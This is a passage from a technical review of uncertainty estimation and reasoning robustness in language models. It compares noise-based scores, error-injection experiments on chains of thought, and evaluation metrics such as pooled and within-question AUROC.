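The last column shows how far the embeddings would have to move to make the two tokens equally likely. Wen and colleagues prove that, if the gap changes roughly linearly, a very sensitive token must be close to a tie. But a token close to a tie isn't necessarily very sensitive. The confidently predicted "4" is slightly closer to a tie than "We", although its sensitivity is 70 times lower. A near-tie, like a forking point, is also not necessarily an error.

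### Locating the first wrong step

Wen and colleagues tested the scores on answers known to be wrong, drawn from MATH and ten logic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), such as working out who is lying or tracking objects as people swap them. GPT-5.2 marked the first wrong step in each answer, and its choices agreed with human judgement about 91% of the time. A score succeeded if at least one of its three highest-ranked tokens fell in that step. The comparison included the weight noise that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TokUR*.

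These success rates are averages over four open models on MATH and three on BBH, calculated from the individual results. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Score | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Low token probability | 34% | 26% |
| Token entropy | 34% | 24% |
| Small lead over the next most likely token | 36% | 27% |
| Noise in the weights | 37% | 31% |
| Random noise in the embeddings | 44% | 34% |
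| Adversarial change to the embeddings | 48% | 39% |

The adversarial version beat the three probability-based scores for every model on both benchmarks. The rates are harder to interpret because they depend on how long the wrong steps are. If a wrong step contained a tenth of the tokens, at least one of three tokens picked at random would fall in it 27% of the time.

With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, the adversarial version still did best or tied for best on MATH. Random noise was less reliable. When the test allowed five tokens, random noise found the wrong step in 39% of Qwen's answers, compared with 45% for token probability. This experiment included only about 60 wrong answers per model.

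Many failures come from points where the model had several good ways to continue. In one logic problem, Qwen2.5-7B's sensitivity peaked higher at the word "what", after "let's summarize", than at the actual mistake. Correct answers also contained isolated peaks.

The multi-sample baseline, Graph Uncertainty, generates several answers and checks how consistently each sentence's content recurs across them. The sentence it ranked highest was the first wrong one 20% of the time on MATH and 18% on BBH, compared with 34% and 31% for the adversarial score summed over each sentence. Wen and colleagues found that Graph Uncertainty also flags the steps after the first mistake, often more strongly than the mistake itself.

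Suppose ten solutions agree until a difficult step, where six take one route and four take another. In one of those four, the sentence at the split has support from four solutions. Those four then diverge further, so the next sentence might have support from three and the one after that from two. The last sentence looks the most doubtful, even if the mistake happened at the split and the last sentence follows correctly from it.

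This explanation is convincing, but the result doesn't rule out other multi-sample methods. Graph Uncertainty was designed for factual claims, so Wen and colleagues had to adapt it by automatically clustering similar reasoning steps. They didn't compare embedding noise with resampling from each step, which would measure the uncertainty remaining at that point.

Comparing multiple sampled answers is much better than adding embedding noise for detecting whether an answer contains an error. Wen and colleagues measured how well each method separated right final answers from wrong ones on one algebra task and one logic task. Agreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on algebra and 0.82 to 0.88 on logic, depending on the model. Random embedding noise had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 on algebra and 0.64 to 0.76 on logic. They suggest that noise scores lower because only one or two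 tokens in a wrong answer may stand out, while the model confidently builds the rest on the mistake. A user could therefore use agreement to find doubtful answers and embedding noise to decide which step to check first.

### Errors of fact

Embedding noise worked less well on FactScore, a test in which models write short biographies and a checker judges each factual statement. The table gives the AUROC for separating true statements from false ones:

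| Model | Token probability | Random noise | Adversarial change | Graph Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Wen and colleagues warn that their method may miss factual errors, and offer two explanations. A false statement may come mostly from knowledge the model stored in training, so noise in the preceding text makes little difference. Alternatively, the text may contain a phrase that the model strongly associates with a wrong fact. In a biography of Billy Snedden, a model correctly called him an Australian politician, then wrongly said he was born and studied in Melbourne. The association between "Australian politician" and "Melbourne" was probably too strong for small noise to disturb.

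In the two-token formula, weak dependence makes $\nabla m$ small, and a strong false association makes $1-p$ small. Repeated sampling can still detect errors from weak dependence if the model guesses differently from run to run, but not errors from a false association if the model repeats them consistently. Graph Uncertainty's high scores suggest that guesses were common in this test. Commonsense questions also draw on stored knowledge, so the same weakness may affect them, but Wen and colleagues didn't test any commonsense benchmark.

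### Noise in the weights

Zhang and colleagues developed TokUR to judge whole answers, but Wen and colleagues used it to find individual steps. TokUR treats slightly altered copies of a model as a sample of the plausible models in the Bayesian uncertainty formula. The original model writes the answer, and the altered copies only recalculate the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $n$ columns, an altered copy uses

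$$W = W_0 + U' \epsilon^{\top}.$$

Here $U'$ contains the $r'$ directions in which the matrix produces its largest outputs, and $\epsilon$ is an $n \times r'$ matrix of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_q$. Restricting the noise to a few directions makes it low-rank, which saves computation. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries, but with $r' = 8$ the noise requires only 32,768 random numbers. Zhang and colleagues add noise only to the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention the network gives to each earlier token.

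They apply the Bayesian formula to each token: the entropy of the copies' averaged probabilities is the total, the average of their separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the rest is epistemic. Suppose two copies choose between "4" and "6":

| First copy, 4 / 6 | Second copy, 4 / 6 | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

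In the first row, all the copies spread their probability across tokens in a similar way. In the second row, each copy puts most of its probability on one token, but the copies favour different tokens.

The uncertainty of an answer is the sum over its $T$ tokens:

$$\tilde U(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} U(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of this sum over sampled answers equals the model's uncertainty about its whole output. That includes uncertainty about wording, so the sum can be high even if every run would reach the same final answer. The sum also tends to grow with length. If models write longer solutions to harder problems, length alone may help the score identify errors.

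They compared TokUR with token-probability signals on three sets of mathematics problems. MATH500 contains 500 MATH problems, and DeepScaleR is a harder collection from several sources. The last four columns give AUROC:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Self-certainty | DeepConf | TokUR, total | TokUR, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 25.6% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
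| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 44.4% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DeepScaleR | 14.3% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 48.6% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 85.7% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepScaleR | 24.9% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

DeepConf did better than TokUR on GSM8K with both models, although Zhang and colleagues describe TokUR as consistently better than the other methods. TokUR's advantage on the harder sets is large enough to be useful. With the larger Llama model, the half of the MATH500 answers with the lowest total uncertainty were 74.0% accurate, compared with 48.6% overall. But that total is a sum over tokens, so it can benefit from answer length in a way that self-certainty and DeepConf, which average over tokens, can't. Comparing TokUR with length alone would show how much of its advantage comes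 from the noise.

Some of the AUROC also comes from differences between questions. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,500 mathematics problems by how often another model failed them. Wrong answers had higher uncertainty than right ones at every level of difficulty, but the separation generally weakened as problems got harder.

The main comparison omits plain agreement among final answers, but Wen and colleagues compared it with TokUR on two tasks with three models each, and agreement had a higher AUROC in all six cases. The gap was smallest for Llama on algebra (0.91 against 0.90) and largest for Qwen on logic (0.88 against 0.71). However, agreement requires several complete answers, while TokUR needs only one answer and several recalculations.

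Splitting uncertainty into two kinds seems to add little in mathematics. Total and aleatoric uncertainty had almost identical AUROCs in every row of the table, differing by at most 0.0004. Epistemic uncertainty ranked answers about as well on the harder sets and slightly worse on GSM8K. Since the questions leave little room for ambiguity, most of the "aleatoric" part must reflect the model's choice of words and steps.

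On factual statements, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty gave opposite results. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B for FactScore and measured precision in the half of the statements with the lowest uncertainty. Overall precision was 52.4%. Selecting by aleatoric uncertainty raised it to 61.5%, but selecting by epistemic uncertainty lowered it to 45.3%. This drop counts against the interpretation that epistemic uncertainty identifies missing knowledge. It is consistent with Wen and colleagues' warning that a false fact can remain stable under noise.

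TokUR did better than the token-probability scores on logic puzzles. On zebra puzzles, which require matching people to attributes from a list of clues, its total uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.71, while the best competing score was slightly below chance at 0.48. On code generation, TokUR and DeepConf were about equal.

Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to choose among repeated answers, keeping the most certain 10% and taking a vote. With 256 answers per MATH500 problem, the larger Llama model reached 65.3% accuracy using epistemic uncertainty and 64.3% using DeepConf. The results don't show whether either method beats an ordinary majority vote over all 256 answers.

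### Noise in latent reasoning

In latent reasoning, a model works through intermediate steps as lists of numbers and writes no words for them. An earlier method called Coconut trains models to do this by feeding the network's last hidden state, the vector it computes just before choosing a token, back in as the next input. Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, run the same loop on ordinary models without extra training, and add noise to produce different answers:

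$$h_{t+1} = f_\theta(h_t + \eta_t), \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2 I).$$

$h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $f_\theta$ is one pass through the network and $\eta_t$ is the noise. The formula allows noise at every step, but Jerge and Evans added it only to the first hidden state. The model took up to eight latent steps before it wrote an answer. For each question, they generated five such paths and counted how many reached exactly the same answer.

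The next table compares accuracy on a single ordinary run with accuracy on the questions where all five paths agreed. Coverage is the share of questions with unanimous answers, calculated from the published agreement counts. MMLU covers 57 subjects and is mostly non-mathematical.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy, one run → unanimous | GSM8K coverage | MMLU accuracy, one run → unanimous | MMLU coverage |
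|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% → 91.2% | 57% | 65.1% → 87.3% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4% → 93.6% | 39% | 53.7% → 85.6% | 27% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 69.5% → 93.0% | 52% | 47.7% → 77.5% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.5% → 95.1% | 59% | 36.8% → 39.1% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.0% → 95.2% | 39% | 54.1% → 83.5% | 36% |

Jerge and Evans report lower GSM8K coverage, from 31% to 53%, because they divide by 1,000 questions. Their agreement counts add up to only 800 or 900 per model, and they don't explain what happened to the remaining questions.

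Their headline claim is that unanimity reduces error from 40–70% to below 15%. The 40–70% range is the error rate for answers with low agreement, not the models' usual error rate. On GSM8K, single runs were wrong 27–38% of the time, and unanimous answers 5–9%. That is still a large improvement, but answering only when all runs agree leaves about half of the questions unanswered.

The 15% limit doesn't hold on MMLU. Unanimous answers were wrong more than 15% of the time for three of the five models, and 61% of the time for gpt-oss-20b. For that model, accuracy stayed between 33% and 39% at every level of agreement, so agreement was almost no help in predicting correctness.

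The gpt-oss result may partly reflect a faulty setup. The model produced unusable output when Jerge and Evans fed back its final hidden state, so they fed back the state from its first layer instead. But its single ordinary run, without the loop, also scored only 36.8% on four-option questions. That is surprisingly low for a model that solved nearly every AIME problem in the tests by Del and colleagues, and the cause may be a problem with the prompt or with how answers were extracted.

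Much of the benefit may come from running the model several times rather than from latent noise. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a single ordinary run scored 71.0%, five paths without noise scored 76.4%, and five paths with noise scored 78.2%. Running the model five times without noise therefore provided three quarters of the improvement. This comparison measures accuracy after a vote, so it doesn't show whether noise makes unanimity a better sign of correctness. Jerge and Evans would need to compare the error rates of unanimous answers with and without noise at the same coverage to show that.

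### Choosing the amount of noise

Methods that recalculate the probabilities of a fixed text need very small noise. While the effect is roughly linear, doubling $\sigma$ quadruples every token's random score and leaves the ranking unchanged. This probably explains why Wen and colleagues found similar performance over a range of noise sizes, although they checked only one BBH task with one model. Increasing the number of random draws from 10 to 20 helped slightly, and going to 40 made almost no difference. They give their default $\sigma$ as 0.0001 in one place and 0.001 in another, so a replication should test both.

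The same scaling makes TokUR harder to interpret. With small noise, doubling $\sigma_q$ roughly quadruples the estimated epistemic uncertainty, even though, like a change of temperature, it doesn't change what the model has learned. A threshold chosen at one noise level therefore won't work at another.

NoisyCoconut needs noise large enough to change the course of the reasoning. Jerge and Evans tried noise from zero to 50 times the length of the hidden state and chose 20% of that length. At 20%, accuracy was within 2 to 5 percentage points of normal, and at high levels it fell to near chance. In a smaller test with five paths, accuracy on GSM8K was 77.8% with 50% noise and 78.2% with 20% noise.

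All three methods need access to the model's internals, so they cannot be used on commercial models that return only text. Random embedding noise requires control over the inputs to the first layer, and the adversarial version also requires gradients. TokUR alters the weights. NoisyCoconut feeds hidden states back into the network, and its trouble with gpt-oss-20b shows that even an open model may not work with the standard configuration.

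## Putting errors into the reasoning steps

A false statement placed in a reasoning step is more informative than numerical noise, which has no meaning from which to predict its effect on the answer. If an experimenter changes "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 7 = 12" in a chain and the model continues, we know both the right answer and the answer the model will reach if it relies on the altered line. This method needs no access to the network's internals, only a model that will continue from edited text.

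Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. In one of their examples, a woman has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the altered step has her buying 7. The model can then do one of three things:

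| What the model does | Continuation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | "So she has 8 apples total." | 8 |
| Corrects it | It points out that the problem gives 3, not 7, and adds again | 8 |
| Carries it forward | "She now has 12 apples." | 12 |

Ignoring the error and correcting it both lead to 8, so they can be distinguished only by reading the continuation, and the text often doesn't make clear which happened. Jia and Mu had a language model label the continuations, using four versions of the instructions. Among continuations with the right answer, the share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the version. Two people then labelled 500 continuations by hand. Of the 119 that the study had counted as corrections, they labelled 86 as ignoring the error.

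The difficult cases are those where the model calculates with the right number and never mentions the wrong one. It may have noticed the error and silently replaced it, or it may never have used the altered line. The annotators always agreed on whether the error had carried through to a wrong answer, so the rate of carried-through errors is the more dependable one.

### Harder questions, more carried errors

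The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, with the labels from the original instructions:

| Measure | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors carried forward | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Errors corrected | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Errors ignored | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Accuracy before any change | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate on all three benchmarks, carried errors forward more often: 12.4% of the time on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. Within MMLU, where every question has four options and the kinds of alterations were the same, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 52.2% in college mathematics and 53.7% in global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that the written chain determines the answer on hard questions but mostly has no effect on it on easy ones.

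Lucky guesses could produce much of the same pattern. Gemma got 93% of the psychology questions right and 36% of the college mathematics questions. If it answers some questions reliably and picks at random among four options for the rest, about 3% of its correct psychology answers are guesses, compared with 59% of its correct mathematics answers. If any change to the reasoning makes it guess again on those questions, three in four of the new guesses will be wrong. This gives error rates of 2% and 44% even if the content of the altered step has no effect. The observed rates are higher, so the false claims probably do have an effect, but its size is unclear because none of the seven kinds of alteration was a harmless rewording that could serve as a comparison.

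The BBH figure is also too high. Annotators checked 35 BBH continuations that the scoring program had marked as carrying the error forward, and found that 14 had reached the right answer, which the program had misread. In a small random sample, they found carried errors in 6 of 25 BBH continuations, 4 of 27 from MMLU and none of 8 from GSM8K. The benchmarks rank in the same order as before, but the gap between BBH and MMLU is too small to rely on.

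This matters for commonsense questions because the misread answers were all words or option letters. The BBH tasks closest to everyday judgement include sports understanding (deciding whether a sentence about sport is plausible) and causal judgement. The study reported carried-error rates of 85.1% and 72.3% on these two tasks and recorded no corrections on either, but some of those errors may be scoring mistakes.

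Numerical answers are safer to score. When Jia and Mu changed numbers or operators, Gemma carried the error forward in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's word problems and 64.5% on the long calculations in BBH's multistep arithmetic. Whether the wrong number was made larger or smaller mattered little. The gap between the tasks may reflect their structure as well as their difficulty. In a word problem, the model can go back to the quantities in the question, but each step of a long calculation usually needs the previous result.

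Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the deviance their regression explains, and the kind of alteration for 0.8%. These shares exclude the variation in outcomes that the regression leaves unexplained. The regression ranks multistep arithmetic as the hardest category, yet Gemma carried false verbal claims forward only 18.6% of the time on that task, less than half the BBH average. Within the same task, the kind of alteration made a difference of 46 percentage points.

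Errors placed early did more harm. Across all the benchmarks, Gemma carried forward 33.5% of errors at the first position, 27.4% at the middle position and 22.5% at the last. This is partly because an early error has more later steps to affect.

### Errors in a solution the model didn't write

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models on GSM8K. They gave each model the opening of the benchmark's own solution, once intact and once altered, and compared how often it finished with the right answer. They used 100 problems for each of the five kinds of alteration.

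The losses below are averages of the individual results, in percentage points. The smaller models are Ministral 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and GPT-4o-mini. The larger ones include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2.

| Alteration | Example | Loss, five smaller models | Loss, eight larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 9 × 4 = 15 | 40.6 | 3.9 |
| Changed units | 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds | 15.4 | 4.4 |
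| False claim credited to the problem's author | The author thinks 40 + 5 = 4 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Missing steps | The solution jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:" | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant additions | Remarks about birth years | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Inserting arithmetic errors cut Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22% but did not reduce the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one problem, the altered step gave 42 + 14 as 54 buttons. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash, given a different false sum, called it a typo and recalculated. Mistral Large started over from the problem statement and got the right answer without naming the mistake. Jia and Mu's annotators found such cases hard to classify.

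Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal measure robustness as accuracy with the altered solution divided by accuracy with the intact one. This ratio rose by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in model size when the arithmetic was wrong, by 0.07 when the units changed, and by 0.03 or less for the other alterations. These slopes are rough because the sizes of several commercial models are guesses.

Two of the alterations don't test error detection very well. Changing the units leaves the solution correct, and some of the questions don't specify a unit, so part of the loss from this change may come from answers that are correct but given in seconds. In one published example of the irrelevant additions, the altered text already contained the final answer, and the model only had to copy it. With 100 problems per test, differences of a few points between large models could also be due to chance.

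### Reasoning models continuing their own chains

Reasoning models look much sturdier in a study published at ICLR 2026. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each continued its own chain after one of seven changes:

- Harmless changes: another model adds a correct step, or rewords the chain so far.
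- Noise: random characters in one step, or a paragraph from Wikipedia in its place.
- Misleading changes: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain about some other topic.

The researchers used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They made each change at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the chain, and sampled eight continuations every time. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight were right.

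By that standard, the models recovered from almost every change in all three subjects. Larger models generally did better, and early changes did more damage. On logic problems with a wrong step inserted 30% of the way through the reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 63.4% of the time and the other eight between 94.2% and 99.8%. With five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, the smallest model was right 45.6% of the time and the others between 84.9% and 99.1%. Some of the smallest model's failures would probably have happened without the wrong steps, since a model that solves a problem once may not solve it every time.

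The threshold of five correct answers is lenient for estimating uncertainty. A 5–3 split between two answers counts as robust, but its answer entropy is 0.66 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers.

In mathematics, rewording the chain reduced accuracy more than inserting a false statement. The rewording made the text more assertive, and the models continued in that style. The share of sentences expressing doubt about earlier reasoning fell from about 15% to about 8%. For several models, rewording the first tenth of the chain shortened the chain by around 60%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that phrases such as "let me check" help models recover. However, the rewording changed everything before the cut, while the other interventions changed a single step. GPT-5.1 also classified 7 of 100 reworded mathematics chains as no longer containing equivalent reasoning.

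A more direct test partly supports their conclusion. On the logic problems, they added "Wait" right after each change. This raised the share of robust results by 20.5 percentage points when the change had diverted the model to an unrelated topic early in the chain, but by only about one point when the change was a wrong step or a false fact.

### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is mostly about small models, because wrong arithmetic lowered the accuracy of the larger models in *Fragile Thoughts* by only about four points. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 96% to 61%, whereas DeepSeek's reasoning model built on it answered 95% of logic problems correctly after a wrong step. These results come from different tasks, so they are only weak evidence that reasoning training helps.

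Von Recum and colleagues made a better-matched comparison by testing whether two versions of Qwen3-30B could find the first mistake in a given chain. One version was trained for long reasoning and the other for ordinary instructions. In word sorting, the reasoning version found 50.8% of the mistakes and the other found 2.8%. The figures were 76.8% and 57.2% in logical deduction, but nearly equal in multistep arithmetic, at 76.4% and 76.0%, so reasoning training doesn't improve error detection on every task.

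It may also matter who wrote the altered chain. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points on GSM8K when it continued altered versions of the benchmark's solutions. In Jia and Mu's study, where it continued its own altered chains, it carried errors forward only 12.4% of the time. But the two tests also used different errors. Most of Jia and Mu's changes to Gemma's GSM8K chains swapped an operator, and Gemma carried swapped operators forward less often than changed numbers (2.6% against 8.6%).

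Von Recum and colleagues exchanged chains between reasoning models and found that it made little difference which model had written a chain. The smallest model was robust on 65.3% of problems when continuing its own altered chains and 67.1% when continuing those of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B was robust on 99.3% with its own chains and 97.1% with the smallest model's. Robustness seems to depend more on the ability of the model that finishes the chain than on which model began it.

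The chance to self-correct probably explains more. GSM8K's solutions have only a few steps, and a model asked to complete one may continue from the part it receives without checking it. A long chain gives a reasoning model room to reread the question and solve the problem again. Von Recum and colleagues also excluded every problem that any of their models had failed, which removed many of the questions where an error would be hardest to correct.

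Jia and Mu's results for a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model fit this explanation. The model carried errors forward in 5.1% of cases on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BBH. But Jia and Mu altered the solution that the model writes after it has finished thinking. By then it had probably reached an answer, which it could copy if the thinking was still in its context.

An older design puts the faulty reasoning in the prompt's worked examples rather than in the model's own chain. Zhou, Tao and colleagues did this in 2024 with NoRa, a benchmark of noisy rationales for mathematical, symbolic and commonsense tasks, and found that the noise can increase errors. That result concerns how readily a model imitates bad examples, which is a different weakness from relying on a wrong step in the problem it is solving.

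### Right answers with wrong explanations

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, look for cases where the answer survives a disturbance but the reasoning doesn't. Their method, MATCHA, alters the question instead of the chain, and the model has to state its answer before it explains it. The token version inserts random tokens into the question, then replaces some of them with others chosen to increase

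$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c - \lambda \mathcal{L}_a,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures how far the explanation has changed, $\mathcal{L}_a$ measures how far the answer has changed, and $\lambda$ adjusts for their different lengths. The embedding version makes small numerical changes to the question's embeddings for the same purpose.

In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. After MATCHA added stray text including "amps-bal", a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model still answered 16. In its explanation, the model then treated "Amps-bal" as a fourth person with 2 balloons and got 18.

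The results cover the questions a model answered correctly before the disturbance. The success rate is the share where the answer stays right but GPT-3.5 judges the reasoning to be wrong. The unattackable rate is the share where both stay right. In the remaining cases the answer becomes wrong. The table averages the published results for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SingleEq is a set of one-step arithmetic problems, and StrategyQA is the commonsense benchmark.

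| Version and dataset | Both right (unattackable rate) | Right answer, wrong reasoning (success rate) | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, SingleEq | 55.0% | 5.8% | 39.2% |
| Tokens, GSM8K | 28.4% | 11.6% | 60.0% |
| Tokens, StrategyQA | 58.8% | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| Embeddings, SingleEq | 41.3% | 2.8% | 56.0% |
| Embeddings, GSM8K | 53.2% | 10.1% | 36.7% |
| Embeddings, StrategyQA | 41.3% | 18.3% | 40.4% |

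Jiang and colleagues conclude that multi-step and commonsense reasoning are the most fragile. The success rates are consistent with this, but the token version's unattackable rates are not, because StrategyQA has the highest rate of the three datasets. StrategyQA's success rate is high partly because fewer of its answers changed. Among the answers that did not change under the token version, the reasoning was wrong in 29% of cases on GSM8K and 19% on StrategyQA. The embedding version reverses that order, but it allowed changes six times as large on StrategyQA as on GSM8K.

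Yes-or-no answers make the comparison even harder. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model got 56.2% of the StrategyQA questions right before any perturbation, not much better than guessing, so many of its right answers may not have rested on sound reasoning. On GSM8K, the five models had to answer before reasoning and therefore got only 9.9% to 24.8% of the questions right, so those results come from a small and probably easy part of the benchmark.

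Measurement error is large compared with the effect. GPT-3.5's verdicts differed from human ones about 20% of the time, and the average success rates are all below 20%. Human reviewers also found that the token changes altered the meaning of 12% of the StrategyQA questions they checked, compared with 6% for GSM8K and 2% for SingleEq.

MATCHA's design also limits its conclusion, because the answer comes first and the explanation can't have produced it. MATCHA shows that an explanation written after the answer can be wrong even when the answer is right, but not that a chain written before the answer has no influence on it.

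### What an unchanged answer leaves open

Suppose a model takes an altered step into account with probability $u$ and, when it does, repairs the error with probability $d$. The answer then changes with probability $u(1-d)$. These two imaginary models get the same score:

| Model | $u$ | $d$ | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every step and repairs most errors | 1.0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Seldom uses what it has written | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |

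An unchanged answer is evidence of sound reasoning only if the model repaired the inserted error. If the model instead ignored the altered step, the original step probably didn't affect the answer either. Stability under this test therefore does not measure confidence in the reasoning.

The length of the chain can help separate the two cases, because a model that reacts to an error should generate extra tokens to deal with it. In eight of the nine models that von Recum and colleagues tested, the chain grew more after a wrong step than after a correct step written by another model. For the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen, for instance, it grew by 8.8% after a wrong step and hardly at all after a correct one. This suggests that those eight models detected at least some of the errors.

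Another option is to remove the step, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023 by deleting steps or making the model answer early. The 2025 resampling test by Macar and colleagues is stricter because it also checks whether the removed idea comes back later. If neither removing a step nor corrupting it changes the answer, the model probably didn't need the step.

So far, a model's hidden states haven't reliably shown whether it will ignore an error. Jia and Mu trained a classifier on Gemma's hidden states to predict this, and it agreed with a human annotator on 66.7% of cases. Always predicting "ignored" would have agreed on 60.6%.

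None of these experiments shows whether stability separates right answers from wrong ones, because they all begin with questions the model had answered correctly or with a correct solution. Suppose a model misreads "3 more apples" as "3 times as many" and answers 15. If it ignores altered steps, it will answer 15 every time, and this wrong answer will get a perfect stability score.

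## What the validation tests establish

Unlike the altered-step experiments, most of the other studies compare an uncertainty score with known answers. They use several different tests, and a good result on one supports only some uses of the score:

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC pooled over questions | Choosing which questions to answer | Whether the score can choose between answers to one question |
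| Within-problem AUROC | Choosing between answers to one question | Whether to answer that question at all |
| Calibration | Treating the score as a probability on similar questions | Whether the score separates right from wrong |
| Selective prediction | Setting a threshold for a known mix of questions | Where the threshold should be for another mix |
| Locating a wrong step | Knowing where to look in an answer that is wrong | Whether an answer is wrong |
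| Gains in voting | Using the score to pick a final answer | Whether the score or the extra samples caused the gain |

R2C, for example, ranked answers to MuSiQue well, yet abstaining by its score was hardly better than refusing every question.

### Ranking questions and ranking answers

Suppose a model writes ten chains for each of two questions. On the easy question nine chains are right, and all ten score 0.9. On the hard question one chain is right, and all ten score 0.1. Together they give ten right answers and ten wrong ones, which make 100 pairs:

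| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | Right answer scores higher | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | Wrong answer scores higher | 0 |

The score is perfectly calibrated and has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but it is the same for all ten answers to a question. Every pair of answers to the same question therefore ties, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.50 and weighting a vote by the score has no effect.

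Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues made this argument in 2025 in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, with a similar example. They also compared four confidence signals on nine open models and four benchmarks, sampling 30 chains per question. Their measure, within-question discrimination, is the share of right–wrong pairs from the same question in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The last column shows how many samples a confidence-weighted vote over ten answers saved, compared with a plain vote of equal accuracy:

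| Signal | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating of 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Self-rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average probability of the output | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated signal saved the fewest samples, while within-question discrimination correctly ranked all four signals by samples saved. With only four signals, though, a measure with no predictive value would get the order right one time in 24. The study compared discrimination with calibration measures but not with pooled AUROC, so the case against pooled AUROC rests on the reasoning in the example. The savings also look larger than the improvement in accuracy because a plain vote improves slowly as samples are added. At ten samples, P(True) raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, but a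 plain vote needed almost nine more samples to match it.

Within-question discrimination differs slightly from within-problem AUROC. It counts every pair of right and wrong answers equally, so a question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers contributes 225 pairs, while one with a 29–1 split contributes 29. The printed formula also gives no credit for ties, so the two-question example would score 0 instead of 0.50. A rating of 0 or 1 must produce many ties, yet its reported score is 52.2%, which suggests that the actual calculation gave ties half credit.

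Answer entropy has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.50 because all the runs on a question share one value. It can help a system decide whether to answer, but not which answer to give. An answer's share of the runs varies within a question, but using it to weight the vote only strengthens the majority.

Conversely, a score can rank answers correctly within each question but poorly across questions. Suppose right answers score 0.3 and wrong ones 0.2 on the easy question, while right answers score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8 on the hard question. The within-problem AUROC is 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.19. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gives the right answer to both questions, but a system that abstained on low scores would abstain on the easy question first.

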